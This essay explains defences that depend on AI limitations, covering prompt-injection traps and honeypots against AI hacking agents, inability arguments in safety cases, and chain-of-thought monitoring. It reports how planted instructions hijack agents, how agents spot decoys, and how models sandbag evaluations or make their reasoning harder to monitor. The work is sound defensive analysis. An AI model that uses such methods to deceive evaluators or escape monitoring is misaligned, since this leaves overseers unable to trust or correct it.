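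After the expiry date, the defence switches off unless the owner renews it on the basis of a new test. Without an expiry date, an old defence can stay in use without anyone deciding to keep it or rechecking the assumption it depends on. The shop set the expiry at 11 months because the check needs just over ten months to earn back its set-up cost and has a mean life of 12.

With a fixed date, the shop may retire a defence that still works. But after a good retest it can extend the date in an afternoon, and SHA-1's history suggests that organisations are far more likely to keep a defence too long than to drop it too early. Defences with a high x need an earlier date, set by Mosca's sum.

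### Retesting with attackers who adapt

A defence that stops older attacks may fail against someone who has studied it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported breaking most of the published language model defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. Many of these defences had looked strong in their original tests. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the first evaluations of several defences overestimated their strength. A retest that only reruns the old attack script with a newer model would repeat that mistake.

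UL's engineers get the blueprints, and the shop's testers should likewise get the check's design, a record of its past failures, several tries per account, and as much money as a fraudster would spend. The testers should include people as well as software. Rando and colleagues point out that, when they wrote, human experts were still better than automated methods at finding the worst attacks on language models.

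They also warn about using one AI model to judge whether an attack on another has worked, as researchers often do. If the defence relies on the same model as the judge, or a similar one, it may get a nearly perfect score simply because both miss the same attacks. The shop should therefore count a fake as successful if it opens an account, regardless of how the vendor's software rates the video.

The number of tries depends on the price in the assumption. If one attempt costs a fraudster 50 cents, fakes reach $10 each when 5% of them pass. The number of failures in a row needed to rule out a success rate of *p*, at 95% confidence, is

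n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

To rule out with 95% confidence that 5% or more of fakes get past the check, the shop needs 59 tries with no passes, which cost about $30. To rule out 1%, it needs 299. If one of the 59 fakes passes, the check hasn't necessarily failed, but the shop can no longer rule out a 5% pass rate and should run more tries that day. The calculation covers only the methods that the testers used, so 59 failures by a tester who made little effort are weak evidence that the check works.

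Model releases are obvious times to retest, but attackers can also gain an ability through better tools, a price cut or a new open-weight model. Developers also update closed models without announcing it, and Rando and colleagues note that testers then can't be sure which version they are testing. The three-monthly retest is meant to catch these changes. Running the same attacks on one open-weight model whose file never changes also helps. If its score rises, the testers have found a better method, but if only the newest model's score rises, the AI has improved.

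### Noticing a failure in daily use

Retests miss attackers who use methods the testers didn't think of, so the shop also needs a signal from its live accounts. The number of fakes the check rejects can't serve as that signal, because it falls both when attackers submit fewer fakes and when more fakes pass.

Instead the clerk can review a random sample of the accounts that the check has accepted. If one in twenty is fake and he recognises every fake he sees, 59 reviews a week give him a 95% chance of finding at least one. The shop would then probably notice the failure within a week or so instead of after three months. The reviews also keep the clerk in practice in case he has to take over at short notice. Once a month somebody should slip a known fake into his sample to check that he still spots it and that his report reaches the owner.

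### Layers that rest on different limits

Security advisers like to recommend several layers of defence. Suppose the shop has two, each with a 20% chance of failing within a year, and fraudsters have to beat both. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has)

If the two layers fail independently, the second still fails in 20% of the years when the first does, so both fail in 4% of years. If both rest on the same AI limit, the second may fail whenever the first does. Both would then fail in as many as 20% of years, and the second layer the shop paid for would add no protection.

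| Relation between the layers | Chance that both fail within a year |
|---|---|
| Independent | 4% |
| When one fails, the other fails half the time | 10% |
| Same limit, always fail together | 20% |

Independent layers also give the owner time to replace one that fails, because the other usually still works. If the shop notices a failure immediately and needs a month to put in a new layer, the chance that both are down at once at some point in a year falls from 4% to about 0.8%. Layers with a shared limit don't give the owner this time, because they fail together.

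A video check and a voice check could fail together because both depend on AI being unable to imitate a person. Two picture puzzles from different vendors also share an assumption. To find such overlaps, the owner can write down what each layer assumes AI cannot do, then count how many layers would still work if AI gained one of those abilities.

Even limits that look unrelated may end together, because a new general model can improve at many things at once, as Mythos Preview did. If one release raises the scores against both layers in a retest, the owner shouldn't use the 4%. It is therefore better for one layer not to depend on an AI limit. That layer could be a security key for a bank's telephone service, and for the shop it is the bonus after the third purchase.

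### Replacing it and switching it off

If the replacement exists only as a plan, R includes all the time needed to build it. The shop should build it while the check still works, run it on a small share of customers, and measure how long the change takes. Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler told MeriTalk that readiness means being able to respond quickly when the recommended algorithms change, not only supporting today's. A rehearsal will also reveal anything forgotten that still depends on the old defence, as Mailhide depended on Google's first CAPTCHA.

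NIST's two stages, deprecating and disallowing, also work for retiring a defence. If a retest comes close to the failure price, the owner deprecates the defence, which means that nobody may rely on it for anything new and anyone who keeps using it must accept the risk in writing. If a retest reaches the failure price, the owner disallows the defence. When a defence depends on a limit of AI, the two stages may be days rather than years apart, and a sudden jump in AI capability can mean the owner has to skip the first. The owner should agree on the thresholds before launch, because people who have paid for a defence and got used to it will find reasons to wait for one more test.

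The owner can keep an outdated puzzle running against the crudest programs if it costs little and annoys few people. But the owner should remove it from the list of protections, so that nobody counts it when deciding what other defences are needed.

Retiring a defence takes more work when its failure is retroactive. A toolmaker whose image cloak has failed should stop offering it for new pictures and tell existing users which versions no longer protect them, so that they can take down what they still control. A newsroom that drops a deepfake detector needs to recheck old videos. Both need to keep records from the first day of who used the defence, when, and in which version, because they can't reconstruct them later.

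## Deciding whether to set traps for attacking AI agents

Companies have long set traps for intruders on their networks. A *honeypot* is a decoy server that no employee has any reason to use, so anyone who connects to it is probably an intruder. A *false credential*, also called a canary or honeytoken, is a password or access key that raises an alarm when somebody tries it. AI hacking agents have made a new kind of trap possible, because an agent reads whatever the servers it attacks send back and may follow instructions that the defender has hidden there. Hiding instructions in this way is called *prompt injection*, and attackers also use it against companies' own AI assistants.

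Some products combine all of these traps, but the traps don't all depend on the same thing. A planted instruction works only as long as AI models mistake text they read for orders from their user. A false credential works as long as the attacker doesn't know which keys are real, and a better model doesn't necessarily help the attacker find out. The owner should therefore decide about each kind of trap separately.

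### What the first traps achieved

In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) presented Mantis, a free program that puts decoys next to a computer's real services. One decoy is a file server that accepts anonymous logins. When an agent logs in, the server adds a message to its reply, telling the agent that it has nearly succeeded and should now run a certain command. Display codes hide the message from people, but the agent still reads it. Mantis waits for the login because only an attacker is likely to exploit the decoy, and because the researchers found that agents were easier to steer after making some progress.

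The command can send the agent into a *tarpit*, an endless tree of fake folders with names such as "credentials_dump". It can instead make the agent give the defender control of the attacker's computer.

The researchers tested three agents, PentestGPT (which they adapted to run without a person), AutoPenAgent and HackingBuddyGPT, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines rated "very easy". Without Mantis, the best agent broke into them about 95% of the time. With Mantis, the agents succeeded in under 3% of runs, and Mantis stalled or took over the attacker in about 95%. Easy targets made the test harder for Mantis because an agent could break into the real service within a few steps, but nobody had prepared the agents for planted instructions.

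In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) described 15 techniques, most of which exploit weaknesses of language models other than prompt injection, such as biases, limited memory and the way models split text into small pieces. The researchers report protecting all 11 of their practice machines.

These techniques and later ones can stop working for quite different reasons:

| Trap | Weakness it needs | What would end it |
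|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | The agent obeys text it finds | Training against prompt injection, or a filter |
| Endless folders | The agent keeps searching without result | A limit on steps per target |
| Thousands of names in each folder | The attacker pays for every word the model reads | Software that shortens long replies |
| Text that sets off safety rules | The model refuses to continue | An open model without those rules |
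| Decoy server | The agent takes it for a real one | A list of the decoy's known giveaways |
| False credential | The attacker can't tell which keys are real | A leak of the list of false keys |

Some of these remedies already existed in 2024. HackingBuddyGPT cut off long replies by default, so the huge folders added little to its running costs.

### Planted instructions

Almost everyone except the defender wants this AI limit to disappear. Developers have a strong commercial reason to fix it, because a company whose AI assistant reads e-mail doesn't want it to obey a stranger's message. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), two of whom had helped create Mantis, write in *Say Shibboleth* that developers increasingly train models and build the surrounding software to resist planted instructions.

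A planted instruction can abruptly stop working when a model is updated. *pwning sonnet with data science*, a blog post by technoyoda, describes an informal test of the same simple planted instruction on an older and a newer version of Claude Sonnet. The older version sometimes obeyed it and the newer one never did, although technoyoda suspects that the newer version is still vulnerable during long, vaguely worded tasks.

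The owner can't use trends in the length of tasks that AI can do to predict when this limit will end, because an agent can get better at long tasks and still obey planted text. An adaptive attacker can defeat the trap before then by filtering out hidden text, making the agent give up on a target after a set number of steps, or running it on a sealed-off machine. The trap may never work against such an attacker, but it could keep working for years against careless attackers with old models.

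A newer variant exploits the attacking model's safety training. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys and false credentials, hides a short text in a false secret to make the model refuse to continue. IT Brief UK reports that in 152 runs with five leading models, the text cut the share of runs in which the agent gained administrator rights from 57% to 5%. This trap might outlast ordinary planted instructions because developers want to keep their models' safety rules. But developers also have a reason to stop models from refusing work because of something they read, and an attacker can remove the safety rules from an open-weight model.

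Other traps only slow the agent down. Tracebit (2026) reports that, across six models, its traps raised the average model cost per objective reached from $1.33 to $31. In one test, an agent running on the open model GLM took 31 minutes instead of 4 to reach its first objective, but still reached it in all ten runs. The extra 27 minutes help only if an alarm goes off and a person or program responds in time.

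When a planted instruction stops working, the attacking agent ignores it and the owner may not find out. The failure doesn't expose anything from the past, so the loss depends mainly on which precautions people skipped because they trusted the trap. An owner who put off a security fix because Mantis was running could lose a great deal.

Planted instructions can also stop agents that the owner didn't mean to catch. If a company's own AI is searching its files for leaked passwords and finds text designed to make models refuse, the AI may stop before it finishes. Mantis reduces this risk by sending its message only after a break-in.

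The owner can reasonably use planted instructions that stall an agent if they cost almost nothing and sit inside a decoy that raises an alarm whether or not they work. But nobody should count them as protection when deciding which other defences the company needs, and they need retesting with every major model release.

### Striking back

Mantis can also take over the attacker's computer. Models often recognised a direct command to open a remote connection as malicious. Telling them to download a file from the target and run it worked better, because they ran the file without checking it. In the tests, this succeeded slightly more often than the tarpit, because the agent had to obey only once.

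The benefit is doubtful outside a laboratory. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese point out that a savvy attacker will run the agent on a machine that contains nothing of value. They kept their own experiments on isolated systems because of the ethical and legal problems of *hacking back*, which means breaking into an attacker's computer in return. *Say Shibboleth* says that Mantis's counterattack and BlackSea, a project that leaves booby-trapped files for intruders to run, aren't generally applicable because such methods can count as hacking back.

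Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, and being attacked first may not make it legal. The attacking computer may also belong to a third party, because attackers often work from hijacked machines. In July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came from a test that OpenAI was running. A counterattack could have damaged OpenAI's systems before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

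The trap could therefore harm an innocent party, and the owner might be unable to repair the damage. That risk is too great however long the trap might plausibly keep working, so private companies should not use this kind of trap.

Some traps stop just short of intruding on the attacker's systems. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a decoy that requests an API key, the code that lets a program use a paid service, so that the attacking agent sends its own. Recording what an agent sends to the owner's server is very different from using that key to enter the attacker's account. The owner should get legal advice before doing anything with the key other than reporting it.

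### Decoy servers

A decoy server works only if the attacker mistakes it for a real one. The evidence on whether AI agents make this mistake seems contradictory at first.

In the original *Honeyquest* (2024) study, 47 people, 35 of them professionals, looked at snapshots of computer systems and marked what they would attack. They fell for traps about 37% of the time. The traps also distracted them, cutting their chance of finding a real weakness by about 22%.

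Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3.ai, which sells security testing, repeated this with 21 AI models in *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026). They used 174 snapshots and collected 10,962 decisions, three per model for each snapshot. According to the company's white paper, *Hacking the Hackers*, the models fell for the traps 78.5% of the time. Even when a model's written reasoning identified a trap, the model attacked 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 10%, but they fell for them at similar rates, 73% and 68%.

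The white paper concludes that companies should make their bait obvious and plant it everywhere. But the models also marked 77.6% of the real weaknesses, almost the same as the share of traps they marked. They may have marked nearly everything that looked weak, since there was no penalty for a wrong mark. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered a single prompt, without tools or memory. An agent with a limited budget in a real network has more reason to leave a suspected trap alone.

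Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested agents that did have tools. They sent agents running on three open models against networks containing three well-known free honeypots, Cowrie, Conpot and GasPot. One group of agents got an ordinary prompt, and the other got a prompt that also explained the honeypots' published giveaways. The first group identified 19% of the honeypots and the second 97%. The second group mistook the one real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time.

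Both groups had seen the same signs at nearly the same rate. The models could already recognise the decoys and only needed to be told what the signs meant. So no limit on AI ability still protects the owners of these three products. The products still work against attackers who haven't read the research or don't bother to change a prompt. PentestGPT, which wasn't told what the signs meant, got stuck or invented its findings on 626 of 1,008 honeypots.

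The result may not apply to a decoy that a company builds itself, because nobody has published the signs that reveal it as a decoy. But some agents with the ordinary prompt worked out on their own that a server accepting any password is suspicious.

A general warning can have the opposite effect from a list of giveaways. hrbrmstr describes a Tracebit study in which AI agents were much less successful when told that decoys might be present. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a similar finding for 130 professional human testers. This may be because the warning made attackers hesitate over real targets too, without helping them identify the decoys. If so, a network's owner may benefit from announcing that it contains decoys without identifying them.

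Agents can also skip a suspected decoy to save money. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that ranks targets by how genuine they look, how serious their flaw is and how much the agent has already spent on them. Once inside a target, the agent tests whether the machine can send data out. A responsible owner blocks a honeypot's outgoing traffic so that intruders can't use it to attack others, but the block can reveal the decoy. In the paper's test network, every genuine machine could send data out. A company can make this test less reliable by also blocking unnecessary outgoing traffic on its real servers, which is sensible anyway.

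An agent can get past decoys without recognising them if it finds a real way in first. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, let an agent attack a service that leaked a real access key on one page and had decoys on others. In both runs with decoys, the agent found the real key and exported the protected records in six requests without touching a decoy. Two runs are weak evidence, but they fit with the Mantis results. The Mantis decoys were often easier to break into than the real service, so the agents tried them first, whereas Ghifiardi's agent already had the key it needed.

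Newer decoys are designed to keep the agent engaged. AgentTrap's replies build on each other, and its developers tested it on eight agents. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that moves a detected attacker to an isolated copy of the service. It also cites AgentSnare, which leads agents to an imitation server. AgentSnare's reported results show no real break-ins on 15 test tasks, with three tries at each. Before relying on such results, a buyer should ask whether the testers gave the attacking agent a list of the decoy's giveaways, as Cordeiro and colleagues did.

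When a decoy fails, the owner hears nothing, just as when there is no intruder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder is in the network this month and the decoys would catch 60% of intruders. A month without an alarm lowers the chance to

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%

If agents learn to avoid the decoys and only 10% of intruders set them off, the chance that an intruder is present after the same month without alerts is 9.1%. An owner who still thinks it is 4.3% may cut back the searches that would have found the intruder.

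Decoys can also become targets. Cordeiro and colleagues found that one malformed message could freeze Conpot, which imitates industrial equipment. Simple monitoring still showed its network ports as open, and its log showed nothing. The researchers could also change the station name that GasPot, an imitation fuel-tank monitor, gave to later visitors, which would corrupt the data its owner collected. These are ordinary bugs, and the researchers reported them to the developers, but many owners don't install updates. The same paper cites an internet scan in which 27% of honeypots had gone without an update for 31 months.

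Decoy servers are worth having if a company can maintain and isolate them and treats them as an alarm. They shouldn't replace any protection on the real servers. A small company that would install a well-known honeypot and forget about it should probably do without one.

A company that tracks attackers over time can also use decoys to try to learn which AI model an attacker is using. The traps in *Say Shibboleth* make an agent do something revealing before it gets what it wants, such as write a note explaining a change to the system, and the wording helps identify the model. The method picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time, and the right software around the model from four candidates in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, their writing still gave useful clues. Identifying the model doesn't stop an attack, and the company has to collect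 new writing samples as new models come out, so most companies have little use for the method.

### False credentials

The sentence for a false credential might be "No AI can tell this key from a real one for less than the attacker would pay." If the company issues false keys the same way as real ones, with the same format and similar names, even an expert can't tell them apart by looking. The attacker has to try a key to find out, and trying a false one raises the alarm. The protection depends more on keeping the list of false keys secret than on a limit of AI.

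The chance of an alarm then depends mostly on choices the owner makes. Suppose an intruder finds ten keys, three of them false, and tries four at random. The chance that at least one is false is

1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7) = 83%

If a better model lets the attacker recognise two of the false keys, for example because their names are too tempting, the chance falls to 50%. It falls to zero only if the attacker recognises all three or gets in without a key. The white paper's advice to make bait obvious is therefore risky. A file called passwords.txt may catch more of today's agents, but it is also the first thing an attacker will tell an agent to avoid. The owner can plant some obvious keys as long as others look ordinary.

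Real attacks suggest that agents try the credentials they find. Tracebit says the agents in the attack on Hugging Face took cloud credentials from one of its machines and used them to see what else they could reach. False credentials are meant to catch this behaviour, though Tracebit sells them and so has an interest in making the connection.

Ghifiardi ran 60 sessions to measure how much a false key adds to ordinary security. The attacker was a small open model that had been told where to look. When the service leaked a real key, the agent exported the records in 20 of 20 sessions. After Ghifiardi closed the leak, the agent never succeeded. It also never succeeded when a false key replaced the leaked one, and in 19 of those 20 sessions the system detected the agent and cut it off.

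All of the prevention came from closing the leak, and the false key added an alarm. With only 20 sessions in each group, the attackers' true success rate after the leak was closed could still be as high as 16%, and larger models may behave differently. But the experiment gives a useful rule for placement, which is to fix a real weakness first and then leave a false key where the real one used to be, so that an intruder looking for the old leak will find the false key.

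Automatic responses can make the alarm much more valuable. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, the system blocked an intruder within about 0.3 seconds of a login to a decoy, even though the intruder also held a valid key. Another client kept working normally.

Automatic blocking is a problem when the agent is legitimate. People rarely try a password they happen to find, but AI agents may. In another of Ghifiardi's runs, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the false one, tried that instead and lost access. Suppose a company's own agents run 10,000 sessions a month and one in 1,000 makes this mistake. The company would get ten false alarms a month, so if one real attack also triggered an alarm, only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine.

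The owner can limit the harm by keeping false keys out of places where legitimate agents work, and by blocking only the agent that used the key. Ghifiardi's system lifted the block after 15 minutes, which reduces the harm from a mistaken block. That may be too short for a serious attacker, so somebody needs to look at the alarm before the block ends.

A false credential can stop working without the owner noticing if the list of false credentials leaks, or if someone publishes a pattern shared by all of one vendor's keys. This failure doesn't expose anything that was safe before, and the owner can issue new keys in an afternoon. False credentials need little upkeep and don't require removing another control, so by the value formula they are worthwhile even if they work for only a short time. Most companies should deploy them, provided that they keep looking for intruders in other ways when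 no alarm sounds.

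## Relying on what a developer's own model cannot do

AI developers rely on weaknesses in their own models, just as a company that sets traps for AI agents relies on weaknesses in somebody else's. A developer can justify releasing a model without strong safeguards against a particular harm by arguing that the model is too weak to cause it. This is called an inability argument.

### How the argument works

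Developers can set out an inability argument in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that the British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965 and that engineers are supposed to maintain each one until the system goes out of service.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI. Their version of the inability argument comes down to five steps:

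1. Name the harm, such as terrorists using the model to develop a biological weapon.
2. Find the ability the harm requires, by having people who play the attacker list the ways to cause it with an unrestricted model.
3. Test for that ability with *proxy tasks*, which are safe to run and which a model must be able to do if it is to cause the harm.
4. Add a margin, because users may find better prompts and tools than the testers did.
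5. Conclude that the model can do without the safeguards a more capable one would need.

The third step is the hardest. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to train the model on examples of people doing the proxy tasks and then check whether it still fails.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked through a cyberattack example. The harm is that someone without technical skills finds and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The argument holds if the model can't raise this person's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues start with the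 least sophisticated attack that would do unacceptable harm, since a model that can't help with that is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

They also list ways the argument could fail. Under commercial pressure, testers may choose tasks the model does badly. A hostile state may have better training data than the testers. Attackers may use the model in a way nobody foresaw, so the template includes a plan to watch for new kinds of attack and take the model offline if necessary. But a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product, and can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

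A model can also fail a proxy task for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure was poor evidence that it couldn't attack industrial machines. AISI reported that by May a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

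The Lyptus test of GPT-5.3 Codex gives a rough idea of how large the margin should be. A bigger computing budget alone increased the length of hacking task the model could manage by about 1.8 doublings. If that is typical, a developer who tests with the smaller budget needs a margin of almost two doublings between the tasks the model can do and the task the harm requires. The margin would have to be larger still to allow for better tools and prompts.

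Researchers did not expect the inability argument to last. Clymer and colleagues rated it strong for weak models and poor for powerful ones, because an AI that could do half of all mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rest on inability, and that developers will later have to argue that a dangerous ability won't lead to harm.

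### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling severe risks, accepts a model's lack of ability in place of extra safeguards if the model is below the *High* threshold in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches the *Critical* threshold, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development.

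OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model on 5 February, still uses the inability argument for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI could rule out High capability. OpenAI had already stopped using the argument for biology. It stopped using it for cybersecurity with this model, the first it treated as High in that field.

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that all of them required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. A model that lacks any one of these skills therefore falls short of High. OpenAI tests each skill separately. When it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts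 refusals as successes so that it doesn't mistake unwillingness for inability.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) puts that model below High because even occasional mistakes would prevent large-scale attacks. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High for the same reason. For a while, then, the argument relied on AI being able to attack but not reliably. This is a weak limit because reliability tends to improve with each model.

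GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could be due to chance. The gain was clearer on simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries.

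The security company Irregular, which also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found no general jump in capability. The model succeeded in 86% of Irregular's simulated network attacks. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI hadn't treated as High, succeeded in all of them, though the software around the models differed. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks.

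OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High capability but couldn't rule it out. That was the right standard, because an inability argument needs evidence that the model lacks the ability and fails as soon as the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's three tests work as an early warning, because a model can pass all of them and still be less dangerous than High implies.

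Such tests also assume that a model does not deliberately do badly, and that assumption had weakened by then. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues had called this behaviour hypothetical, but Apollo Research reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology. Apollo also warned that the model's progress in other tests could reduce confidence in arguments that rely mainly on inability.

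### From High to Critical in seven months

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in its next model, Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, less than seven months after the company's first High model. A year before that confirmation, the *GPT-5-Codex system card* had put OpenAI's coding model below High.

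A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

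Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test built on repaired flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network gives independent evidence of how fast such a limit can disappear. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer relying on Opus 4.6's failure to finish would have had little margin, because the next model averaged only six more steps and sometimes finished. Even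 ten failures in a row would have been compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company. Failing an easy test is good evidence for an inability argument, because a model that fails it would almost certainly fail against a harder target. Once a model passes, though, the test no longer supports the argument, and the developer needs either a harder test or safeguards. AISI is building simulated networks with defenders in them.

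### Whether the safeguards were ready

OpenAI had safeguards in place when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. Eleven weeks earlier, in November 2025, its models were still below High, but OpenAI wrote that it expected one to cross the threshold soon, and its internal Safety Advisory Group had recommended faster investment in safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, gave strikes to accounts that misused the model, and asked frequent users of its riskier functions to verify their identity. The Safety Advisory Group judged these safeguards sufficient, based on a report that OpenAI published only in part.

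One of these safeguards itself relies on what a model cannot do. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the monitoring system sends high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at hacking. Its limits should hold fairly well because OpenAI isn't making it any smarter. However, better tools could still make it more dangerous, and the safeguard works only if the monitor recognises that a request is high-risk.

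OpenAI needed to protect against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. It delayed the release to strengthen both protections, then judged them sufficient. When testers used known types of tricks to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight tries would get past Astra's refusals about half the time. OpenAI therefore also uses software to check requests and answers, investigates accounts, and restricts the most advanced functions to a small group of testers.

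The safeguards during development weren't ready in time. In July, agents in another OpenAI test had broken into Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the incident and the early evidence about Astra made the work on monitoring and containment more urgent. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to better isolate and monitor its systems. It kept a large training run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller ones on 1 September.

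OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but a developer can confirm that a model is Critical only after training it for some time. To comply, OpenAI would have to guess the model's level and prepare for it in advance. The timing can be calculated in the same way as for replacing encryption. If a developer needs six months to build the next set of safeguards and expects the inability argument to hold for another seven, it should start within a month. If it waits until a test first gives a worrying result, it will have to stop training or continue without protection.

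### Reasoning that people can read

Some of Astra's new safeguards depend on a different limit of AI. OpenAI runs software that reads the model's reasoning and stops the model when it seems to be planning something forbidden. This works because today's models write out much of their reasoning, in a text called the *chain of thought*, before they act or answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model might be unable to avoid writing out its reasoning. Most language models produce text one piece at a time. For each piece, information passes once through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can't return to an early one unless the model writes it down and reads it again. A short calculation fits into one pass, but a long chain of steps doesn't, so for sufficiently hard tasks the model has to use the text as working memory.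 People can usually understand that text because models learn to write from human language.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning assumes that no AI can plan serious harm without writing the plan down in words we can follow. Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model has to write out from reasoning that it could do silently but tends to write out anyway. Monitoring benefits from both, but a tendency can change more easily than a limit on what the model can do. The researchers say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on each.

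About 40 researchers signed the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They support investing in monitoring because it already works fairly often. Models that cheat in a test or obey a planted instruction often write that they are doing so, so a monitor that reads this text can catch things it would miss by watching only their actions. The text can also reveal a bad goal before the model acts on it, or show that a test is broken. No method of oversight catches everything, so it is valuable to add one that fails for different reasons from the others.

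The same researchers warn that this readability may not last. Developers could lose it in several ways:

- They reward only correct answers, and the reasoning drifts away from ordinary language over long training.
- They reward the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive, and it stops reflecting how the model reached its answer.
- They reward pleasant answers, which indirectly changes the reasoning because the same parts of the model produce both.
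- They build models that can do more steps internally before writing anything.

Any of these could make models less readable without anyone intending it. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure readability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If readability drops during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version.

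The researchers also worry that monitoring may give people a false sense of safety, because harmless-looking text is poor evidence that a model is harmless when the task doesn't require written reasoning. They recommend monitoring only as an addition to other methods. At the same time, they worry that a firm promise to keep the text as it is could prevent developers from using training methods that make models behave better.

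A safety case could rest on monitoring a model's written reasoning only if it also included an inability argument, which claims that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. To establish this, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for testing which dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning. If a model's reasoning has become unreadable, developers could instead train another model to translate it, but someone would then have to check the translation.

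*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a simple way to detect a decline in monitorability. A general-purpose language model rates the chain of thought for *legibility*, meaning whether a reader can follow it, and *coverage*, meaning whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A developer would see the scores fall before the monitor starts to miss things. But a model could score well on both and still conceal some of its reasoning.

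### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

A small sign of drift appeared in February 2026. Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in non-Latin script, about 34 times the share in GPT-5's. They were mostly foreign words that made sense in otherwise English sentences, so a monitor could still read them.

On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. The system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast reports that control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had been reassured to find that models struggled to control their reasoning text.

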